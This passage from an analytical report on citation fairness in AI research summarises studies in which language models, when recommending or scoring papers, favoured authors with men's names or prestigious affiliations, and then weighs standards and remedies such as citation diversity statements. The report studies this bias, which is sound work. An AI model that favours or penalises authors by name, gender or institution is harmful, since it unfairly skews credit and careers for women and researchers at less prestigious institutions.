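The mix of countries was less even. From 2018 to 2021, papers from American institutions dominated what both accounts shared, while China's share of AI preprints was rising and the American share had begun to fall slightly. The real imbalance may be smaller, because many papers had no recorded affiliation and some researchers working abroad for American organisations were counted as American.

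### Language models that recommend papers

Researchers now use language models to search the literature and choose references. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether authors' names affect these choices, using 660 recent articles, 30 from each of 22 fields. A model received an article's title and abstract with a list of 20, 30 or 48 papers that the article cites, and was asked to pick the ten most relevant. The listed papers had invented authors with typical English names, either all men or all women. Each paper appeared under both kinds of name, so differences in content cancelled out.

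The table shows how much more or less often each model picked a paper when its authors had men's names, calculated from the study's bias index.

| Model | Lists with mostly men's names | Lists with mostly women's names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +6.4% | +4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.2% | +2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | +4.1% | −4.1% |
| Claude Haiku | +3.3% | −5.8% |

GPT-4o favoured men in both kinds of list, while the two Claude models favoured whichever gender was more common. GPT-4o-mini's preference was not statistically significant in most conditions. No model showed a significant preference when a list had equal numbers of men's and women's names. GPT-4o's result there is puzzling, since a simple preference for men's names should also appear in balanced lists.

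In AI, women are a minority in almost any realistic list, so both patterns would work against them. If women wrote six of 30 papers, a model that ignores names and picks ten will include two of theirs on average. With GPT-4o's preference, the average would be about 1.9, or 5% fewer. This is close to the 6.3% shortfall that Nakajima and colleagues measured in computer science, but the effect would be that large only if authors copied the model's choices unchanged.

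The preference was weakest in the social sciences and tended to grow with the length of the list. Telling GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet not to favour men or the majority, and not to guess gender from names, reduced the preference only modestly.

Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, to name 50 important scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and language processing. Compared with lists of 50 scholars chosen by citation counts and expert judgment, the models' answers showed no significant preference for men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the comparison lists contained, but the difference was not significant.

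Both studies can be right because they measure different things. A model that lists famous researchers from memory mostly reproduces who is already famous. If 10% of the scholars on the experts' list are women and 10% of those the model names are too, the test finds no bias, even if other women are missing from both lists because readers under-cited them. In the experiment on references, the model chose between papers it could read, and only the names changed. A model could name famous women as often as the experts do and still slightly favour an unfamiliar paper with men's names on it.

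The scholar lists were also too short to reveal a small preference. If women's expected share of each of two 50-person lists were 15%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 14 percentage points. The models were also unreliable. When Tian and colleagues asked for important papers, only 20% of Claude's recommendations, 15% of ChatGPT-4o's and 3% of GLM's counted as correct.

Language models could also widen a gender gap without reacting to authors' names. In earlier work that He describes, Algaba and colleagues found that models writing reference lists strongly favoured papers that already had many citations. This Matthew effect would hold back women's papers if they start with fewer citations. Tian and colleagues report in their abstract that models tend to recommend highly cited papers, but in their results the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the experts'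 choices.

### Language models that assess papers

Language models already influence human reviews. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2025 organisers tested a system that gave reviewers feedback on their drafts, and 27% of reviewers revised their reviews in response. Some reviewers also let models write parts of their reviews. ICLR hides authors' names, but many journals don't, and a reviewer could paste a preprint that shows the authors' names into a chatbot.

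Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, asked nine language models to rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Each prompt contained the whole paper and the name and affiliation of one invented author. The team changed the name or affiliation and compared the ratings. The table shows, for six of the models, how often each version of an accepted paper got the higher rating. The remaining comparisons were ties.

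| Model | Higher-ranked vs lower-ranked university | Man vs woman at MIT | Man vs woman at University of Gondar, Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% vs 7.4% | 14.7% vs 12.5% | 14.1% vs 14.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% vs 9.8% | 12.2% vs 18.0% | 13.3% vs 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% vs 6.2% | 7.8% vs 10.0% | 9.7% vs 12.3% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% vs 5.5% | 5.2% vs 6.2% | 5.1% vs 10.1% |
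| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% vs 2.0% | 2.8% vs 1.4% | 2.1% vs 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% vs 1.1% | 1.6% vs 1.8% | 0.8% vs 1.0% |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities. Their gender preferences were mostly smaller and went in both directions, with several models favouring women. One review called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, while another suggested that the University of Lagos affiliation might indicate limited resources. The invented authors had names typical of each university's country, so the models may have been responding partly to country or ethnicity.

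Most comparisons were ties because the models gave whole-number ratings. The team also calculated a "soft" rating from the probability the model assigned to each number. For example, a model that gives a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 7 has a soft rating of 6.4. With soft ratings, the higher-ranked universities won 68.6% of comparisons for one small model, Ministral 8B, up from 4.3% with whole-number ratings.

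Most of this rise comes from breaking ties, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret it as a much stronger hidden bias. A soft rating of 6.41 beats one of 6.40, so a win can reflect a tiny difference. When ties are excluded, the higher-ranked universities won 74% of comparisons with whole-number ratings and 72% with soft ratings. Soft ratings reveal preferences that rounding hides, but these figures don't show how large the preferences are.

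The models also favoured authors described as senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at top venues over authors with none. Affiliation sometimes changed the outcome. For example, QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when the author was at a higher-ranked university and 17.5% at a lower-ranked one.

Howell and colleagues ran many more trials on far fewer papers. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten articles from the journal *PNAS*, only one of them in computer science, and attributed each to 40 invented names at four American universities. Two of the universities were prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two were not (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). They asked five separate questions 50 times for each combination and added some anonymous trials, which produced 402,500 responses in total.

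The model scored articles from the less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower when it acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with a base rate of 6.7%. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less. Women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in reviewers' scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. This finding remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

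The large number of responses makes these estimates precise for these ten articles and four universities, but provides little evidence about others. All ten articles had passed peer review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Names and affiliations could matter more for borderline papers.

Howell and colleagues also asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same names. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure. Among American full-time faculty in 2022–23, 53.7% of men and 40.8% of women had it. The models therefore seem to associate gender with academic success more strongly than the small differences in review scores suggest.

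### When the model can't see the names

A language model's scores can differ by author gender even when authors' names are hidden. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* used 89,744 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of research quality. The researchers gave ChatGPT only titles and abstracts. They ranked the articles in each of 34 fields by ChatGPT's score and by REF score, then checked whether men's or women's articles ranked higher with ChatGPT than with the REF.

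Articles with male first authors gained more in 23 of the 34 fields. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields and favoured men in 11 of them. Most differences were small. ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to theory, experiments and algorithms than to surveys, so men's articles could gain if men use those methods more often. Differences in abstract complexity didn't explain the pattern.

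The comparison with human judgment is weak, however, because the assessors destroyed the scores of individual articles, so the researchers had to give each article its department's average. Suppose the assessors gave men's articles 3.2 and women's 2.8 in every department, and each department had equal numbers of both. Every article would then be assigned a human score of 3.0. If ChatGPT gave exactly the same scores as the assessors, it would appear to rate men's articles higher than they did, although it had added no bias.

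No published audit of this kind seems to cover models released in 2026. Howell and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, but they collected the reviews between December 2024 and February 2025. Some models from that period favored women and others favored men, so results for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 do not reliably predict how their successors treat women's papers. The preference for prestigious universities was more consistent and may be more likely to persist, but this also needs testing.

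## What fair recognition would require

Whether a citation shortfall is unfair depends on what researchers owe one another when they write a reference list. One could hold them to any of three standards:

- **Proportional citation:** a list should cite each group in proportion to its share of the relevant literature.
- **Equal relevance:** equally relevant papers should have the same chance of a citation, whoever wrote them.
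- **Name-blind choice:** names should play no part in how authors find and choose papers.

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same reference list. Suppose 20% of the papers in a subfield have a woman as last author. A new paper in that subfield cites 50 papers, four of which have a woman as last author.

### Four papers out of fifty

Under the proportional standard, the list should include about ten papers led by women. If each reference independently has a 20% chance of being to such a paper, the probability of exactly k of them is:

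P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50 − k)

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k references from 50. The probabilities for k = 0 to 4 add up to 0.0185, so chance alone would produce four or fewer about 2% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected number | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Women led 20% of the papers, and references are independent | 10 | 2% |
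| Half the references are to older work, of which women led 10% | 7.5 | 11% |
| Women led 10% of the papers on the exact topic | 5 | 43% |
| The references are to ten labs, five papers each, and women lead 20% of labs | 10 | 11% |

*Historical Disparities and Gendered Citation Patterns* (Peterson, 2018) found that part of the gender citation gap in political science came from citations to older work. Citations to recent papers were closer to women's share of authors.

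Even if the 2% is right, it is the probability that an author who ignores gender would produce a list like this, not the probability that this author ignored gender. Suppose one author in ten cites women's papers half as often as they should, and the rest ignore gender. Of 1,000 lists, about 43 from the biased authors and 17 from the others would have four or fewer papers by women, so a list like this would probably come from a biased author. If only one author in a hundred were biased, it would probably come from an unbiased one. In either case, 57% of the biased authors would cite five or more papers by women and attract no suspicion.

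The 6.3% shortfall that Nakajima and colleagues measured would lower the expected number in a single list from 10 to 9.4, which is too small a difference to detect. The shortfall would reach twice its standard error only across about 80 lists of this length. The proportional standard is therefore more useful for checking a journal or a conference than for judging one author.

Fair recognition also requires a benchmark, and reasonable benchmarks can differ a lot. Dion and Mitchell (2020), in *How Many Citations to Women Is "Enough"?*, compiled several for political science. Women were 22% of the members of the American Political Science Association's methodology section, but only 14% of the authors in *Political Analysis*, a methodology journal. For a list of 50, the first benchmark gives 11 women and the second gives seven. Dion and Mitchell suggest that membership may be the better benchmark,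 since bias in publishing could lower women's share of authors. But nobody can cite a member who hasn't published, so membership is a better guide to who should be publishing than to who was available to cite.

A literature review can supply a narrower benchmark. *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, a review of a small area of neuroscience, found that women were both first and last author of 18% of the papers it covered. Dworkin's team derived a benchmark of 6.7% from five leading neuroscience journals. A reference list on this topic with 7% of such papers would look balanced by the field-wide benchmark but very unbalanced by the narrower one.

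### The same list under the other two standards

Applying the standard of equal relevance requires knowing which papers an author could have cited. Suppose an author cites 50 papers, four of them led by women. Experts then read the earlier literature with the names removed and judge 80 papers relevant enough to cite, including those 50. If women led eight of the 80, the author cited 50% of the women's papers and 64% of the men's. Equal rates would have given five papers by women, so the list is only one short. If women led 20 of the 80, the same list includes 20% of the women's papers and 77% of the men's, which is hard to defend.

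The name-blind standard concerns how the author chose the references, so the count of four doesn't show whether the author met it either. An author who chose every reference from its title and abstract would meet the standard whether four of the papers were by women or fourteen were. But colleagues and search engines had already influenced which papers the author saw. If earlier readers passed over women's papers because of the names, those papers now have fewer citations and appear lower in search results, so even an author who ignores names is less likely to find and cite them.

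*Modeling observed gender imbalances in academic citation practices* simulates researchers who meet, tell one another about authors they know, and write reference lists of 70 entries. The simulated men under-cited women even when they had no preference for either gender among the authors they knew. They reached parity only when they favoured women. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because some of it may come from the benchmark. The benchmark was women's share of the simulated researchers, which rose from 36% to 50%, but the authors they could cite came from a fixed set of real papers.

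An author who adds six papers because women wrote them would satisfy the proportional standard but violate the name-blind one. By the relevance standard, the list becomes fairer only if those papers are at least as relevant as the ones they replace. Equal relevance is the most defensible of the three standards because it ties credit to the work, but it is also the hardest to measure. Proportions are therefore useful as a warning sign, and name-blind choice is useful as a selection method.

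### The argument for changing citation habits

The case for asking researchers to cite differently has three premises: citations affect careers, part of the citation gap doesn't reflect differences in the work, and authors can correct that part.

**Citations affect careers.** *Citation bias, diversity, and ethics* (2022) describes citation counts as usually decisive for career advancement. *Promoting inclusive metrics of success and impact* adds that they influence funding, jobs, awards and tenure. One could still object that the adjusted gap is too small to matter, since a hiring committee would hardly notice a 6% difference.

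Even a small citation gap can affect who is selected, because many decisions use a cut-off. Suppose a committee shortlists everyone whose citations would put them in the top 10% of men, and the natural logs of citation totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. If each woman has 6.3% fewer citations than she would otherwise have had, 9.1% of women make the shortlist instead of 10%. The loss is modest, but a job or grant brings time and students, which lead to more papers and citations.

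The premise most open to doubt is that part of the citation gap doesn't reflect differences in the work itself. Reference models match papers by topic and venue but don't measure how useful each paper was, and studies that compare papers on very narrow topics find smaller differences. The test that compared full first names with initials also found no significant effect on women's citations.

However, a gap could be undeserved even if no reader reacts to names. In *Structural causes of citation gaps*, Rubin (2021) modelled two equivalent papers published at the same time, one by a majority-group author and one by a minority-group author. The 100 academics in her simulation were more likely to have links with people from their own group, a tendency called homophily. Each had a 30% chance of hearing about and citing a direct contact's paper, a 9% chance for a contact's contact, and so on. When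 the minority made up 10% of the community and homophily was strong, the majority author received about 67% of the two papers' citations. Without homophily, the two authors received equal numbers.

The model shows that networks can produce a gap between equally good papers, but it does not show how large that gap is in machine learning. Its extreme case assumes much stronger homophily than is observed in computer science co-authorship. Some of the 6.3% plausibly has nothing to do with the work, but that share could be small.

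The best-known objection to asking authors to correct citation imbalances is that only relevance should guide citation. In *When 'Diverse Citations' Replace Diverse Ideas*, Shaw (2025) argues that papers should cite work for its ideas, and that counting authors by race and gender reduces scholarship to a numbers game. In The College Fix's *Academic journal tells authors to consider researchers' race, gender in citations*, Jussim adds that citing work that isn't highly relevant wastes readers' time and can mislead them.

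Rubin replies that researchers can cite only the best papers they know about. An unprejudiced author can therefore miss a highly relevant paper because nobody in their network mentioned it. Shaw's objection is convincing against adding weaker papers to reach a target, but it also gives authors a reason to search more widely. Shaw herself says that scholars should engage with ideas from across their field.

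Individual authors may also be unable to make much difference. Dworkin and colleagues found that men's reference lists accounted for most of the over-citation of men in neuroscience, so men could reduce it by changing whom they cite. But in the simulation of citation practices, citations became equitable only after about 80% of the men changed how they cited.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

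| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity statements | Authors don't notice whom they leave out | Before-and-after and matched comparisons |
| Wider literature searches | Networks and search rankings hide relevant papers | A mathematical model |
| Limits on named preprints during review | Reviewers and area chairs learn who wrote a paper | Observational comparisons, mainly about institutions |
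| Less weight on citations in hiring | Committees turn a citation gap into a career gap | No known trial |
| Correcting names on past papers | Databases divide one person's record between two names | No known study of the effect on citations |

None of these remedies appears to have had a randomised trial that measured its effect on citations in machine learning.

### Citation diversity statements

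FORRT's *Citation Diversity Statement* quotes the 2020 article that proposed the practice, which lists four parts of a statement: why citation diversity matters, the percentage breakdown of the paper's references, how the authors calculated it and the method's limitations, and a commitment to fairer practices.

Mohapatra, Alexandersen and colleagues (2026), in *QUIET*, a neuroscience paper, provide a recent example. They looked up the first and last author of each reference in public profiles and reported these shares:

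| First and last author | Share in the statement | Dworkin team's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two women (WW) | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Man, then woman (MW) | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Woman, then man (WM) | 16.3% | 25.3% |
| Two men (MM) | 54.3% | 58.6% |

The shares in the statement add up to only 85.8%, and the rest is unexplained. If the missing references were divided in the same proportions, the WW share would be 6.3%, close to the benchmark, and the MM share would be 63.3%, somewhat above it. The statement gives no benchmark, so a reader can't tell from it whether the list is balanced. It does acknowledge the limits of inferring gender from names and profiles.

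Reporting the gender balance of their references may make authors reconsider a draft. The *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* gave authors a tool for measuring this balance, and Postle and Fulvio describe the results in *One-Year Update from the Editor-in-Chief*. Of the 135 articles published in 2021, 30 reported their balance, and the editors could compare the submitted and published versions of 24. Between the two versions, the imbalance shrank for MW articles and, to a lesser extent, for WW articles, but hardly changed for MM and WM articles.

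This is weak evidence, because the authors volunteered and the editors had no comparison group. The editors say they can't infer causation from the journal-wide figures. Those figures are also unclear, because all four categories improved according to the text, but MW didn't change according to a caption.

In the matched comparison by Wang and colleagues, 30.8% of the names cited in papers with statements were recognisably female, against 23.8% in papers without them. After adjustment, the share of names with no recognisable gender was 8.6 percentage points lower in papers with statements. The share of English names was 6.1 points higher, while the shares of Chinese, Japanese and Arab names were lower by 3.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. If the statements caused these differences, they helped some women partly at the expense of authors whose gender the software couldn't infer.

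The team's advertising experiment had much the same result with American participants as with participants in Europe and Asia, so feedback can change behaviour, at least towards Western women. But swapping one scholar for another in an advertisement is easier than finding a relevant paper, so the effect on citations could be much smaller.

Publishers have taken different approaches to citation diversity statements. According to Shaw, the Biomedical Engineering Society's four journals invite authors to report percentages by gender and race. *Nature Reviews Psychology* asks authors how they looked for studies by a diverse group of researchers before writing their first draft. Describing the search is less likely to encourage quotas than reporting percentages, and it doesn't require guessing anyone's gender. *What is a citation diversity statement?* (Gendle, 2025), written for the journal's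 publisher, Springer Nature, recommends the statement as a reminder to look beyond familiar sources. Cell Press had suggested that authors could discuss the gender balance of their citations, but it paused the effort in 2023.

Statements remain rare. Wang and colleagues found 239 papers with one when they collected their data in May 2024. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL didn't require them in 2025.

### Wider searches

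Searching online doesn't automatically remove the effect of personal networks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite* points out that Google Scholar ranks results partly by earlier citations, so citing the first result tends to add to an existing lead. In Rubin's model, having academics search online 70% of the time reduced the majority author's lead from 34 percentage points to 24. If the searches had favoured neither author, the lead would have fallen to between 10 and 14 points. The exact figures depend on her assumptions about how people use search results.

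An author could therefore sort results by relevance or date, search for several descriptions of the same problem, and hide names until after choosing. Hiding names would also prevent a language model used in the search from favouring men's names. Reviewers can help by suggesting missing papers. *The power of citation*, a journal editorial, says that reviewers share responsibility for this and that authors should add papers only if they are relevant.

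Fair recognition also requires enough space for references. In a conference talk, Bittermann reports that after a leading psychology journal limited the number of references, the share of references going to authors of colour fell and self-citations rose. Neither change occurred at a comparable journal without a limit. The four machine learning conferences don't count references towards their page limits, so authors have room to cite the work they find, though they may not have time to look for it.

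### Limits on preprints

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the acceptance gap between institutions was concentrated among papers with preprints, so limiting named preprints during review might reduce the effect of institutional prestige. There is little evidence that it would help women.

For several years, ACL barred authors from posting named preprints from a month before the submission deadline until the decision, but allowed earlier ones. It dropped the rule in 2024. In 2025, ACL, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors post named preprints during review.

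A limit would hurt junior authors most, because they need to show their work when they apply for jobs. Suppose each round of review takes four months and accepts 25% of papers. After two rounds, or eight months, 56% of papers would still not be accepted. That delay would hurt a student in the last year of a PhD more than a well-known professor.

Anonymous preprints would be a compromise. ICLR already puts submissions online without authors' names during review, which makes the ideas public and records their date. Authors would lose only a few months of credit, although that credit may be what a job applicant needs most.

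### Less weight on citations in hiring

A hiring committee that ignored citation counts would stop a citation gap from directly affecting its decisions, though it would not change who gets cited. *Promoting inclusive metrics* argues that relying on these counts perpetuates the field's lack of diversity. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment asks institutions not to judge researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in, but a committee can follow that advice and still rank applicants by their own citation counts.

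The main risk of dropping citation counts is that committees might rely more on recommendation letters, famous universities or acceptances at leading conferences, any of which could favour the same people. Reading a few papers from each applicant with the names removed would be better, but it takes time, and specialists may recognise the work. A university could test the change by having two panels assess the same applicants, one with citation counts and one without, and comparing their shortlists.

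### Correcting names

When researchers change their names, for example after marriage or a gender transition, a database may split their record between the old name and the new one. If someone has 20 papers with 20 citations each, divided equally between two names, each record shows 200 citations and an h-index of 10, instead of 400 citations and an h-index of 20. For transgender researchers, an old name on a paper can also reveal their transition to readers.

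NeurIPS changes authors' names in its online proceedings on request without asking for a reason, and the ACL Anthology also corrects names in past papers. ICLR uses OpenReview, where authors can add a new name to their profile and mark it as preferred. These corrections don't change the reference lists of papers that others have already published, and authors who reuse old bibliography files keep citing the former name. ACL's formatting checker therefore warns authors when names in their references look out of date.
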